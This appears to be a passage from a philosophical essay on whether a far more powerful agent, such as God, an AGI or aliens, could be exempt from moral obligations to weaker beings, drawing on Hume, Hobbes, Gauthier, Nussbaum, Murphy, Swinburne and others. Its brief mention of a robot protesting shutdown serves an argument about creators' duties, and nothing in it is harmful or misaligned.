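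Some researchers may well hope to build systems that understand moral reasons and act on them, which could be one way to make a system safe. If this worked, the system would be both aligned and a moral agent. A powerful system could have obligations even if it is hard to make it behave well, just as teenagers have obligations even though they can be hard to raise.

### What might a superior agent lack?

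A superior agent could still be exempt if it lacked a particular ability. It might be extraordinarily good at physics but unable to recognise that anyone else's pain is a reason to stop what it is doing. Or it might recognise the reason but be unable to act on it, like a person with an irresistible compulsion. Rubio is right that an agent's general intelligence does not rule out such deficiencies.

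The size of a gap could also matter indirectly, by causing one of these deficiencies. An agent that thought a million times faster than we do might find a human life as slow as we find the growth of a tree, and might never notice that we were trying to object. If the agent could have found out, its ignorance would at most be an excuse. If it had no way to discover that we have interests, it might be exempt from duties to us. The missing ability would explain the exemption, and an equally superior agent that could understand us would not be exempt.

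So anyone who wants to exempt a superior agent has to identify the ability it lacks. As den Hartogh notes, we presume that adults are competent until we have reason to doubt it, partly because we could not otherwise treat one another as moral equals. We have less right to presume anything about an unfamiliar kind of mind. If an AGI told us that it understood why it should not hurt us, we would want to see whether it could recognise the same reason in new situations and act on it even when that meant giving up something it wanted. If it failed, it might be unable to do these things or only unwilling. A high score in mathematics would be almost no evidence either way.

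God is a different case because theists do not have to test his abilities. They traditionally describe him as knowing everything, including how a tortured child feels and why it matters, and as having complete control over what he does. On this description, he has every ability that an infant lacks. A theist could still argue that our suffering gives God a different kind of reason from the one it gives us, but that argument would have to appeal to God's nature, and the example of the infant would not support it.

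## Do obligations require rough equality of power?

An agent can have every ability that obligations require and still be in a situation where some obligations do not arise. A castaway alone on an island, for example, may be as honest as anyone, but he has no promises to keep because there is nobody to make them to. Several philosophers have thought that a great difference in power also creates such a situation. If they are right, a large gap could exempt the superior agent indirectly, even if that agent is well above the threshold for having obligations.

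Power here means the ability to get one's way when others resist, and agents with greater ability of other kinds do not always have more of it. A chess champion locked in a cell may be much cleverer than the guard who has the key. If power exempts an agent from obligations, the guard has a better claim to exemption than the champion.

### Hume's weaker species

Hume argues in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that we have rules of justice only because they are useful. He is thinking mainly of rules about property and promises. If nature supplied everything we wanted, we would have no use for property, just as nobody owns the air. After a shipwreck, it is no crime to grab whatever will keep you afloat, whoever owned it. The rules are useful between these extremes, when goods are scarce but we can produce more by working together.

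Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among us. They are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks we would be bound "by the laws of humanity" to treat them gently, but would be under no restraint of justice. They could own nothing and would have to give up anything we wanted, with only our compassion to protect them.

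We could therefore take the creatures' house if we gave them a warm shed to live in. We could promise to return the house in spring and then keep it. But we could not beat them for fun or leave them to freeze. A decent owner treats a horse in much the same way, feeding it well but selling it without its consent. Hume says this is plainly our situation with regard to animals.

For Hume, then, the stronger party still has obligations to the weaker one, though fewer than it would have to an equal. This view would not help a theist answer Sterba, because letting someone torture a child to death violates the obligation to treat the weaker party gently.

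Hume's real examples are more troubling. He says that the "great superiority" of Europeans over American Indians tempted Europeans to imagine that the Indians were likewise powerless to resist, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought they were mistaken. But on his theory, they were mistaken about justice only if the Indians could in fact resist. If European weapons had made resistance impossible, taking all the land would have been at worst inhumane, not unjust. Hume also says that men in many nations deny women any property and that women commonly win a share of men's rights by their charm, but hardly anyone now thinks a woman's property rights depend on that.

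Two of Hume's other imaginary cases fit God fairly well. If each of us could survive and reproduce without anyone's help, he says, we would be incapable of justice, because nobody would gain from anyone else's restraint. Adams similarly exempted God because God needs nobody. In Hume's second case, we all care about others as much as about ourselves, so we need no promises because everyone already wants to help. A perfectly loving God would have no use for rules that restrain selfish people. But we would still expect such a God to protect children out of love, so the argument from evil would be as strong as before.

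### Hobbes on irresistible power

Thomas Hobbes goes further than Hume. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues roughly as follows:

1. By nature, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule over everyone else.
2. Nobody can enforce this right, because other people can resist. So for their own safety, people give it up and set up a ruler by common consent.
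3. If any man had irresistible power, he would have no reason to give up his right.
4. So he would keep the right to rule everyone else as he saw fit.
5. God's power is irresistible, so God has the right to rule us and to make us suffer as he pleases.

Hobbes bases this right on God's power alone, not on God's having created us. He finds support in the Book of Job, where God does not accuse Job of any sin but asks where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth. Rubio cited Job for a different point, that God does not try to avoid human condemnation.

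Unlike Scotus's argument, this one could exempt a finite agent, as long as nobody can resist it. Hobbes did not think that any human being met this condition. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, quotes his claim that the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others. Stark replies that human beings are plainly not all equal in this way, since infants and severely disabled people depend on others for their basic needs.

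Hobbes's argument depends mainly on its first step, the claim that everyone begins with a right to everything. If that is true, nobody wrongs anyone until people have agreed to some rules. The strong therefore never had obligations for their power to cancel, and they lack the fear that leads the rest of us to take obligations on. Someone who thinks it is wrong to torture a stranger even without an agreement will reject the first step and has no reason to accept the rest.

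Plato's *Republic* contains a good test of Hobbes's view. A shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible, and he uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Suppose the ring gave him irresistible power. On Hobbes's view, he would then have no obligation to spare the king, although he had one the day before. Yet he still understands why murder is wrong, and the king has just as much to lose. The only change is that nobody can stop him, which seems a poor reason to think he may kill the king.

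### Aristotle on gods, slaves and kings

Aristotle also seems at first to exempt anyone far enough above others from obligations to them. In book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in a chapter on *Reciprocity within friendships*, he says that friendship can survive considerable inequality, as between a parent and a child, but not a gap as large as the one between us and the gods. He adds that we cannot say exactly where friendship stops being possible. He therefore asks whether we would really wish our friends the greatest goods, such as becoming gods, since we would then lose them as friends.

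However, he says in the same chapter that friendship depends primarily on equality, while justice depends primarily on proportion to merit. If a friend who owed me £100 became a god, I might lose the friend, but it is not obvious that I would lose my claim to the money.

*Corresponding forms of friendship and justice*, a later chapter of the same book, bears more directly on obligation. Aristotle says there that no justice exists where ruler and ruled have nothing in common, as with a craftsman and his tool. He defended slavery, and he says the same of a master and a slave considered merely as a slave. But he adds that some justice seems to exist between any human being and anyone else who can share in a system of law or be party to an agreement, which a slave can do as a human being. So even a master's overwhelming power does not remove justice entirely, because justice here depends on the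 slave's ability to share in law or agreements.

In the *Politics*, Aristotle considers a man who so far surpasses everyone else in virtue and political ability that he is like a god among men. Aristotle says there is no law for such a man, because the man is himself a law. If the other citizens tried to legislate for him, he could reply as the lions did in a fable when the hares demanded equality for all. In the traditional version, the lions ask the hares where their claws and teeth are.

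Aristotle's argument is about virtue rather than the strength described in the fable. He sees some justice in banishing citizens who have become too rich or influential. He has serious doubts only about banishing someone outstandingly virtuous, whom he would make king for life. We can trust this man to act well without laws designed for ordinary citizens. If he began to rob his subjects, he would no longer have the virtue that put him above the law. Aristotle also says earlier in the same book that rulers who plunder the people act unjustly.

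### Morality as a bargain

David Gauthier developed the most influential modern version of Hobbes's approach in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He tried to show that rational people who cared only about their own interests would still accept moral rules, because everyone does better by cooperating than by cheating one another. On his view, the right rules are those that such people would agree to in a bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, he thought each person would compare what they give up with the most they could have hoped to gain, and the best agreement would make the largest such concession as small as possible.

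Suppose a strong village harvests 100 sacks of grain a year and a weak village harvests 10. If they trade and respect each other's fields, their total rises from 110 sacks to 120. Each could hope to get all 10 extra sacks. Under Gauthier's rule, each gives up half of that possible gain, so the strong village ends up with 105 sacks and the weak one with 15.

The strong village could instead raid the weak one and take its 10 sacks. Whether this pays depends on what the weak village can do about it:

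| The weak village's position | Strong village's grain if it raids | Strong village's grain if it trades |
|---|---|---|
| Can fight back, so a raid costs 12 sacks | 98 | 105 |
| Cannot fight back, so a raid costs only 1 sack | 109 | 105 |
| Cannot fight back, and the strong village could grow 40 sacks on its land | 139 | 105 |

The strong village does better by trading if the weak village can fight back. If the weak village cannot, trading on fair terms leaves the strong village 4 sacks worse off. In the last case, the strong village drives the villagers out and farms the land itself. The two villages could produce only 120 sacks by cooperating, so the strong village would do better without the weak village even if the weak village offered to hand over everything.

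Stark explains that a theory of this kind gives the strong no reason to accept rules of justice in such cases, and that without rules nothing either side does counts as just or unjust. The weak therefore have no duties of justice either. If the villagers whose land was taken later burned the strong village's barns, that would not be unjust.

When the villagers can't fight back but are still useful, the strong village can do even better by threatening to raid. If the bargain fails, it will raid and end up with 109 sacks, leaving the weak village with none, so cooperation now adds 11 sacks to the total. If the villages split those 11 equally, the strong village gets 114.5 and the weak one gets 5.5. The weak villagers would accept, since 5.5 sacks are better than none, but they would be giving up sacks to the strong village so that it doesn't raid them. John Rawls, whom Stark quotes, denied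 that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice.

Gauthier tried to exclude bargains like this with a condition adapted from John Locke, that nobody may start the bargain with gains made by leaving others worse off. Otherwise, those left worse off would have little reason to keep the agreement. That is a good reason to be fair to anyone whose cooperation you want. But the strong village does not want the cooperation of people whose land it would rather farm itself, so it does not matter to the village whether they would keep an agreement.

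Hume, Hobbes and Gauthier would judge driving the villagers out differently. Hume would say that the strong village does them no injustice by taking their land, but must not leave them to starve. Hobbes would say that the strong village may do as it likes if its power really is irresistible. Under Gauthier's theory, the strong village has no obligation to spare the villagers, though he could hope that it would be kind.

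A great difference in power does not always put the weak in this position. If the villagers expect a raid every autumn, they may stop planting. The strong village then gains 4 sacks in the first year but loses 5 in every later year, because it has nobody to trade with. So as long as the weak can withhold something the strong want, the strong have a reason to be just. A superior agent would lack this reason only if it could easily overcome our resistance and had no use for anything we would do willingly but not under threat.

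### Claims that do not depend on usefulness

Gauthier realised that his theory also leaves out people too disabled to contribute to society. Stark quotes his complaint that modern medicine transfers more and more benefits to people who lower the average level of well-being. Gauthier says that such people are "not party to the moral relationships" that a contractarian theory supports. He makes an exception for the old, who have earned their care by working, and calls care for the handicapped the primary problem.

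In a 1990 article, Allen Buchanan described the underlying disagreement as one between justice as reciprocity and "subject-centered" justice. If justice is reciprocity, only people who can contribute to cooperation have claims to its benefits. On the second view, people have claims because of something about themselves, such as their needs, whether or not they are useful or dangerous to anyone. The weak villagers would then have the same right to their land in every row of the table, because they themselves do not change when their neighbours buy better ploughs.

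Buchanan also observed that whether someone can contribute depends on how a society organises its work, much as Wikler said competence does. If the powerful choose an arrangement that leaves others with nothing to offer, it is hard to see how they can then cite this as their reason for owing those people nothing. So superior agents could not free themselves from obligations to us simply by building an economy in which no human was useful.

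In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argued that the social contract tradition confuses the question of who chooses the rules with the question of whom the rules are for. In the theory, the people who make the contract are roughly equal in power and ability, so they design the rules for people like themselves and leave everyone else until later. One of her examples is Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Sesha has severe physical and intellectual disabilities and will never talk, but she loves music and responds warmly to affection. She could not negotiate a contract, but its rules can still protect her.

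If a superior agent owes us no justice because we are too weak to help or harm it, then healthy adults owe Sesha no justice for the same reason. Gauthier accepted that his theory had this kind of implication. Most people are much surer that Sesha has a claim to decent care than of any theory about rational bargaining, and they would be right to reject the theory rather than her claim.

Hume might say that he can account for Sesha's care too, since humanity requires it. But if she had a claim only to gentle treatment, and not to justice, her carers could use money her mother left her for their own benefit as long as they kept her comfortable, which we would normally call stealing.

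Rawls tried to combine the two approaches. He imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing how talented they are, so nobody can bargain from superior strength. But he also assumed that everyone in their society could cooperate fully, which seems to leave out people like Sesha again. Stark defends him with a reading in which all persons have claims to justice and reciprocity governs only how people who work together divide what they produce. A superior agent that produced great wealth without our help might then not have to share it with us on the terms partners would expect. It would still have no right to take what we had or to treat us unjustly in other ways.

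### When power adds to duty

Other philosophers think that power over a weaker being increases what we owe it. Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that we have special duties to children, friends and clients mainly because they are especially vulnerable to what we do, rather than because we made promises or chose these relationships. If there is one doctor on a plane and a passenger collapses, the doctor has a duty that nobody else on board has, although she has never met the passenger and has promised him nothing.

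*Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* distinguishes the vulnerability all human beings share, because they have bodies and depend on others, from the greater vulnerability of people who face more risk or have fewer resources to deal with it. We seem to have special obligations and greater duties of justice to these people. If so, an agent that could decide with a word whether we lived or died would have very demanding duties to us, because we would be more vulnerable to it than to anyone else.

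Vulnerability does not always create a duty, however. A better shop across the street may ruin a shopkeeper, and a man may be miserable if the woman he loves turns him down, but neither man can demand that the other person give way. Someone who thought human beings did not matter could also accept that we were vulnerable to him and deny that he owed us anything. Goodin's argument works best once we agree that the weaker being has claims. It then gives us a reason to think greater power makes those claims more demanding.

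In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (first published in German in 1979), Hans Jonas argued that we can see the claim directly in the case of a newborn, whose mere breathing obliges everyone around it to take care of it. For Jonas, this is the model for all responsibility, and it does not require the child to give anything back. A contractarian may reply that adults care for babies because babies grow up and support the old. But if doctors know that a baby will live only a week, nobody can expect anything from it in return, and it would still be terrible to leave it in the snow.

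Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, apply similar reasoning to artificial beings with human levels of thought and feeling. They first consider the Hobbesian idea that we owe nothing to anyone outside our social contract. On this view, visiting aliens who had made no agreement with us would do nothing wrong by killing us for their own benefit. Schwitzgebel and Garza call extreme versions of this view "obviously morally odious". They offer little argument that would persuade a Hobbesian, but their example shows what he has to accept.

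Next, Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine that someone builds a conscious robot with human abilities for $1,000 and maintains it for $10 a month. After two years, the owner decides to switch it off and spend the money on a magazine subscription. The robot protests, and the owner replies that it should be grateful for the time it has had. They compare the owner to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who have a son, raise him happily until his ninth birthday, and then kill him painlessly because they would rather buy a boat. The son would not have existed if his parents had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, but that obviously does not make it all right to kill him.

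They conclude that creators owe their creations more than they owe strangers. The more control creators have, the closer their position is to that of a god. Someone who ran a simulated world full of conscious beings, and could change their personalities or send them disasters, would probably have an obligation to make sure those beings did not suffer needlessly. This is nearly the reverse of Adams's argument from dependence, and it supports Maitzen's reply to her about our duties to children.

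The appeal to creation applies to God but not to every superior agent. Aliens who discovered the Earth would not have created us, so they would not have a creator's special responsibility for us. They would still have the ordinary duty not to kill people and, because we would be at their mercy, whatever duties Goodin's argument supports.

### How defenders of reciprocity answer

Defenders of reciprocity often reply that their theory protects more people than its critics suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports several such arguments. Lawrence Becker points out that many disabled people can contribute if society accommodates them, and that everyone else has a reason to insure against becoming disabled. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that cooperation depends on trust, and that people who rely on others for care contribute to that trust when they put aside their fears of betrayal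 or neglect.

Andrew Cohen tries to extend contractarian duties to animals. Suppose Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. If Jane then hurts Rosko, she wrongs both Bob and the dog, although the dog agreed to nothing. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Cohen (2016) argues that contractarianism can give human persons equal standing in some respects and require decent treatment for many animals. He also allows that some beings may have more standing than others, so superior agents might rank above us and still owe us something. But on this account, Jane would owe Rosko nothing if nobody with bargaining power cared about him.

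Peter Vanderschraaf gives a more systematic answer in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011). He argues that critics wrongly assume that only people who contribute can receive the benefits of justice, and he uses a repeated game to show that self-interested people could sustain a different rule. In each round, some people have spare food and others are hungry. Those with food share it with all the hungry, including people who will never have any to give, and anyone who refuses gets no help when they are hungry. A healthy man then feeds his disabled neighbour because he would otherwise go hungry later. Vanderschraaf thinks the real danger is that justice as mutual advantage could include too many beings, perhaps even embryos and some animals.

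This shows that rules based on mutual advantage can protect the vulnerable, but not that they must. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates these two issues. One example answers the objection that such protection is impossible, but not the objection that it depends on circumstances. The same healthy people could share only with those who could repay them, and this rule would also benefit everyone able to enforce it.

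A society of superior agents that needed one another could adopt Vanderschraaf's rule and punish any member that mistreated a human being, or it could agree to ignore us. A lone superior agent that needed nobody, such as the God of traditional theism, would have no self-interested reason to follow either rule, because nobody could make it suffer for breaking one.

Robert Sugden, another defender of Hume's approach, rejects Vanderschraaf's solution. In *Hume's Theory of Justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, he argues that the practice of helping people who can never contribute is not mutually advantageous, and that on Hume's theory it creates obligations of humanity but not of justice. This seems the most honest answer for a defender of reciprocity to give. On this view, the powerless lose something when they have nothing to bargain with, but they keep some moral protection.

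Hume's view also implies that a superior agent that needed nothing from us would still have obligations to us if it could feel compassion. He describes compassion as the only check on how we treat the weaker species, so it is less clear what he would say about an agent that could not feel it. If that agent were exempt from the laws of humanity as well, the reason would be its lack of compassion rather than its power.

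## Could a difference in kind exempt where a difference in size does not?

In Hume's account, the weaker party's protection depends on the stronger party's compassion, which is a feature of human psychology. A superior agent of a different kind might lack compassion, and it might also lack whatever else makes other people's suffering our concern. So a difference in kind might exempt an agent from moral obligations even if a difference in size does not. Some philosophers also think a being could have a higher moral status than persons, in which case its claims would outweigh ours.

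### Murphy's argument from God's nature

Mark Murphy, a philosopher at Georgetown University, argued in *God's Own Ethics* (2017) that the morality that protects human welfare does not bind an absolutely perfect being. In *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*, a reply to a critic, he explains that such a being never intends evil. It may promote its creatures' welfare, but it may also choose not to, without needing a reason.

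This view relies on Joshua Gert's distinction between requiring and justifying reasons. A fully rational agent must act on a requiring reason unless something counts against it. If I find a cyclist unconscious in the road and nothing stands in my way, I have to help. A justifying reason makes an action reasonable without making it irrational to do something else. Rutledge gives the example of someone who could take a doctorate in philosophy or a law degree. The value of the doctorate is a reason to pursue it, but a person who chooses law has made no mistake. Murphy thinks human welfare gives human beings requiring reasons and gives God only justifying ones.

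His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The fact that something is good for one being does not by itself give every agent a reason to promote it.
2. So if our welfare gives an agent a requiring reason, something has to explain why.
3. The standard explanations appeal to our need for cooperation, our sympathy, our human nature, or our position as one person among others.
4. None of these explanations applies to an absolutely perfect being.
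5. So our welfare gives such a being no requiring reasons.
6. A moral obligation to promote someone's welfare involves a requiring reason to do so, so God has no such obligation.

Murphy associates the explanations in the third step with four philosophers. For Hobbes, we need partners because we are vulnerable, and caring about others makes us good partners, but God is not vulnerable. For Hume, we care because we happen to be sympathetic, but a perfect being need not share our feelings. For Aristotle, a good human being has the concern for others that is proper to human beings, but God is not a human being. On the Kantian account, I have to treat my own pain as bad, and consistency requires me to treat yours the same way because you are as real as I am. It is not obvious how this reasoning could start for a God who cannot suffer and so has no pain of his own to treat as bad.

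These steps do not depend on how much greater God is. Murphy's argument would also apply to a solitary creature about as clever as we are, if nothing could harm it, it felt neither pain nor sympathy, and its nature did not include concern for others. The argument would not apply to a human genius a thousand times more capable than anyone else, because the genius would still have a human nature. So the objections to the gap view do not affect Murphy's argument.

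The Kantian explanation may still depend on a difference in size, however. Rutledge suggests that God's value is so great that ours makes no difference to God's deliberations, and he reads Murphy as relying on this "objective value gap". That would bring back Adams's claim about finite goods and its problem, which is that a finite good can still settle a choice when nothing outweighs it. But Murphy does not need the gap. He denies that creatures have intrinsic value, meaning value that does not depend on their relations to other beings, and he regards God as the source of whatever goodness they have. Creatures' goodness could depend on God in this way whatever the size of the difference in value.

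### What if the list is incomplete?

Murphy argues by elimination, so his list of explanations must be complete. Someone might hold that a child's agony gives any agent who understands it and can stop it a reason to do so, whatever the agent's community, feelings or nature. This view needs none of the four explanations, though Murphy could fairly ask what supports it.

Jeff Jordan, the critic Murphy was replying to, similarly argues that pointless suffering makes a world worse, so a perfectly rational God would avoid it even if morality did not require him to. Murphy answers that suffering is bad because of what it does to those who suffer, so an agent has reason to care about the suffering only if it has reason to care about them. He thinks every human being should care about every other human being's suffering, but that God can fail to care about any particular creature without making a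 mistake.

Murphy is right that Jordan needs to explain what "worse" means here. But we don't usually seem to need a prior reason to care about someone for their pain to matter. If a stranger's sleeve catches fire, the pain it will cause is itself a reason to care what happens to him. Perhaps nobody can explain this any further. If so, God may still have a requiring reason, even though Murphy has shown that four theories fail to provide one.

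The argument also has less force when applied to finite superior agents. An alien that could suffer and had plans would be one person among others, so the Kantian explanation would apply to it however clever it was. If that explanation fails, what the alien owes us might depend on its sympathies and its nature. But then any exemption would also cover an alien less intelligent than we are with the same sympathies and nature.

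### Two hungry dogs

Rutledge defends Murphy's first step with the example of his own dog. Food is good for the dog, which gives him a requiring reason to feed her, but few other people have that reason. As long as he looks after her properly, others even seem to have a requiring reason not to feed her. So something can be good for a being without giving every agent a reason to provide it.

In *Forty Contributors*, Sterba replies with a counterexample. Suppose he learns that Rutledge is seriously ill, and soon afterwards the dog turns up on his doorstep, gaunt and agitated. Sterba would surely have a moral reason to feed her. He concludes that he had this reason all along, but that Rutledge's special relationship with the dog normally overrides it.

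The hungry dog makes Rutledge's example much less convincing, because it suggests that ownership settles who should act, not who has a reason to. But it does not refute Murphy's claim that welfare does not give every agent a reason. Sterba is human, so human sympathy or virtue could explain why he has a reason to feed a starving animal. To refute Murphy, he would need an agent that lacked both human sympathy and human virtue and still had to feed the dog. Sterba's argument that rationality requires morality would cover such an agent, if it succeeded.

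Another of Rutledge's dog examples raises a problem for the threshold view. In it, a friend says that their dog, Dante, is morally perfect because he has never done anything immoral. This is silly, since dogs cannot respond to moral reasons. Rutledge accepts that God, unlike Dante, fully understands moral principles. But he says that a moral agent also needs requiring reasons to follow them, so an agent could have all the abilities that obligations seem to require and still have no obligations. Similarly, a golf club's dress code does not apply to me if I am not a member, even if I understand it and could easily follow it.

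A difference in kind could exempt an agent, but the golf club example also shows why this is hard to accept. The dress code applies only to members because they adopted it for themselves, whereas the unconscious cyclist's claim to my help does not seem to depend on our belonging to the same group. If the cyclist turned out to be an alien, I would still have to call an ambulance. Murphy can explain this by saying that human nature gives me a reason to help aliens too. But he would then have to accept that an alien with a different nature might fully understand my injuries, leave me in the road for no reason, and do me no wrong.

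Rutledge thinks the argument from evil survives even if God is exempt from morality. Most theists believe that God loves human beings, and love gives the lover requiring reasons to promote the beloved's good. A man who loves his wife does not first work out whether she is more valuable than other people, so God's superiority would not remove these reasons. Rutledge therefore advises Sterba to replace "morally perfect" with "perfectly loving". Sterba welcomes the suggestion but doubts that this kind of love can support the argument. Murphy holds that God need not love any human being and, according to Rutledge, also thinks that any reasons of love to promote our welfare would just be moral reasons.

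### Does morality bind God as logic does?

Sterba also rejects Brian Davies's view that God is beyond morality. According to Bishop (2021), in *On the Significance of Assumptions about Divine Goodness and Divine Ontology*, Sterba fails to see how radical this view is, since Davies denies that God is "an" agent at all.

Huffling, who develops Davies's position, argued that God, as the creator, has none of the properties that belong to creation, including morality. Sterba replied that intelligence also belongs to creation, so the same argument would show that God is not intelligent. Huffling answered that we call God intelligent only by analogy, since God does not learn things or work them out step by step. He said we can also say by analogy that God is just, but this does not mean that God owes anyone anything. Sterba thinks this is inconsistent. If God has moral virtues by analogy, he says,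 God must also be a moral agent by analogy and have obligations in the same sense.

Huffling has a partial answer to this, because some virtues do not involve obligations. A generous person gives people more than he owes them, and we could call a being generous even if it owed no one anything. Justice is harder to separate from obligation, since a just person gives people what they are due.

Sterba also argues against Huffling by comparing moral requirements with logical ones. Huffling accepts that God cannot both will to create something and will not to create it. Sterba asks why, if logic binds God, a minimal moral requirement such as not torturing innocent beings for fun does not bind him too. Sterba makes the same point against Robin Collins, adding that a God free from logic could not excuse evils as the only logically possible way to achieve some good. Elsewhere, Sterba compares making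 an exception to one of his prevention requirements with making an exception to 2 + 2 = 4.

The comparison between moral requirements and truths of logic or arithmetic is weaker than it looks. God cannot make a square circle because there is no such thing to make. But an all-powerful being could let a child suffer, and a moral requirement is supposed to rule that out anyway. Even if a moral requirement is as certain as arithmetic, it may not cover everyone. Perhaps it is necessarily true that everyone who makes a promise should keep it, but this requires nothing of someone who has never made one.

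Sterba's torture example is also too easy for Murphy to accommodate. Murphy agrees that a perfect being would never intend evil, so he can say that God would never torture anyone for fun. But he denies that God must prevent other people from doing it, and Sterba's argument depends on that requirement.

### One morality for different circumstances

Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion at Oxford, thinks the same very general moral principles apply to God and to us. In *Response to Papers Critiquing "God's Moral Goodness"* (2023), he argues that what these principles require depends on an agent's power, knowledge, freedom and causal role. In his view, human parents are only a small part of the cause of their children's existence, and they have limited duties to them for a limited time. God is far more responsible for every child's existence, so he has far more extensive duties, which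 continue after the child's death. God may also use means that parents may not, such as imposing very serious suffering for the sake of some good.

On this view, a superior agent has different obligations. Swinburne thinks God's larger permissions have limits. In his view, God must ensure that every human life is good on balance, and may permit an evil only if doing so is logically necessary for a comparable good. Whether those permissions could cover the torture of a child is a separate question.

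Murphy rejects Swinburne's assumption that differences in what agents have reason to do must come from reasons they share. According to Swinburne, Murphy's main argument is that God is the source of all created goodness, so created goodness cannot constrain him. But being the source of something does not generally stop it from constraining you. For example, a man who writes a cheque creates a debt that he still has to honour.

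Swinburne objects that Murphy seems committed to saying that whatever God does is good simply because God does it. He argues that promoting the welfare of rational creatures is part of what we mean by "morally good", so not even God could make neglecting them morally good. This seems right about what the words mean, but Murphy can agree, because he claims that a perfect being need not be morally good in this sense. Swinburne answers that a perfect being would surely not let its creatures suffer for no good reason. Murphy complains that Swinburne gives no argument for this, and Swinburne replies that almost everyone, believer or not, finds the opposite implausible.

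Murphy and Swinburne also disagree about how much protection we get from a God who never intends evil. Murphy thinks God used natural selection to produce rational animals, knowing that it would involve suffering but not intending the suffering. He discusses a man who steps on someone's toes on his way to get coffee, although he could have taken another route. Swinburne says that this man intends the harm as a means to his coffee. That seems wrong, because stepping on the toes does not help him get there, and he would be just as happy if the other person moved. But the example also shows that a lack of harmful intent may protect us very little, since a being that never intended our suffering could still let any amount of it happen because it did not care.

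Amir Horowitz, whose defence of the prevention requirements Sterba endorses, argues that Murphy must accept either that God is morally responsible for the evils he allows or that he is not. If God is responsible, the requirements apply to him, because moral requirements apply to every moral agent in the relevant circumstances, and the only special circumstance in God's case is that prevention is easier for him. If God is not responsible, he is not a moral agent, at least where human welfare is concerned. Murphy could accept this second result, since he already denies that God has these obligations. Horowitz sets that possibility aside because he is arguing only against a God who is a moral agent.

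### What does a creator owe?

Murphy also denies that creating people gives God requiring reasons to look after them. Satta, in *Is There a Duty-Generating Special Relationship of Creator to Creature?*, quotes his arguments. Murphy argues that promises bind us because promising is a practice with rules, while creation is purely causal and has no such rules. He also says that God and his creatures lack the equality that parents and children have as fellow humans, and that an artist does not have to pay more attention to her own paintings than to other people's.

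Satta replies that paintings, unlike creatures, are neither sentient nor rational. He also doubts that equality between parents and children explains why parents have duties to them. To find a better explanation, he asks us to imagine being the Game Master of a secret game that lasts several years. The players have not agreed to take part, and the default settings include many pointless hardships, which the Game Master can remove with almost no effort. Satta thinks the Game Master has to make the game worthwhile for the players. He proposes that, in general, anyone who puts a sentient or rational being into wholly new circumstances without its consent must promote its welfare if this requires virtually no sacrifice.

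Satta then makes the Game Master an immortal, nonhuman being of great but limited power that has never met a human. In another version, engineers create the players as adults from a catalogue. The settings the Game Master inherited give most of the players agonising diseases, and tornadoes destroy whatever they build. Satta thinks the duty still holds after both changes, because it depends on the players' moral worth and on what the Game Master has done to them.

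These cases test Murphy's view better than the hungry dog does, because the agent is not human. Still, Satta tells the reader "you are an immortal", so we may be imagining an immortal with a human conscience. Suppose instead that the immortal fully understands the players' agony but feels nothing about it, and leaves the tornadoes on because it can't be bothered to change the settings. Most people would probably still think the players had a complaint against it. Satta does not expect to convince Murphy, who denies that creatures have intrinsic value. But if Murphy's view implies that the players have no complaint, that is a reason to doubt it.

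Satta's principle does not require the superior agent to have created us. It would also apply to aliens who captured human beings for a zoo, but not to aliens who only watched us through a telescope. Sterba (2021), in *Sixteen Contributors*, explains God's duties more simply. On this account, God owes nobody anything before creation, and afterwards his obligations come from the needs of the creatures he has made. If needs create obligations, the aliens with the telescope could also have obligations to us, provided they were able to help.

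Murphy does allow God to take on obligations voluntarily. He says our reasons to obey someone depend on sharing ends with them, so a perfect being could deserve our worship without being entitled to our obedience. But God could impose further norms on himself, for instance by promising that everyone who submits to his will can have a life worth living. Murphy thinks this promise would be enough both for us to owe God allegiance and for God to count as loving us. Without such a commitment, he says, we could no more accuse God of a mistake in failing to give us good lives than we could accuse the natural world. So even if Murphy is right, an exempt being might not stay exempt, but that would depend entirely on its choosing to bind itself.

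### Could anything rank above persons?

Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than a person, so a claim to higher status may not exempt a superior agent either. He treats the abilities that make someone a person, such as reasoning about what to do, as a threshold like Rawls's range property. He thinks that if a drug doubled someone's ability to reason, the result would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

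Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that there could be post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons. He uses Thomas Douglas's distinction between a strong threshold, beyond which no improvement affects status, and a weak one, beyond which moderate improvements don't affect it but a large one might. A language school may put students with different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. Similarly, human beings could all be equals because we fall within one class, even if there is another class above it.

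Buchanan also asks what the higher status would consist in, since nobody has managed to describe it. Agar answers that we should expect this failure if the status depends on a cognitive ability we lack. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof. Likewise, anyone who really understood post-persons' reasoning could do some of it, and so would already be a post-person. Agar admits that we would also expect to fail to describe a higher status if none existed.

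So Agar adds an inductive argument. We know of three levels of moral status: rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. The ability to reason about what to do has no upper limit, so it would be surprising if there were no level above ours. Agar compares this to the argument that intelligent life probably exists elsewhere because the universe is so large. He thinks his own argument is stronger because it starts from three observations rather than one.

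Three observations are still very few, and the number of ranks can be limited even if an ability is not. Universities award bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates, but nobody should infer that there is a fourth degree above the doctorate, even though a scholar can always learn more. Each of Agar's steps also adds something new. Sheep, unlike rocks, can suffer, and persons, unlike sheep, can hold one another accountable. Being much better at something we already do might not be a step of this kind.

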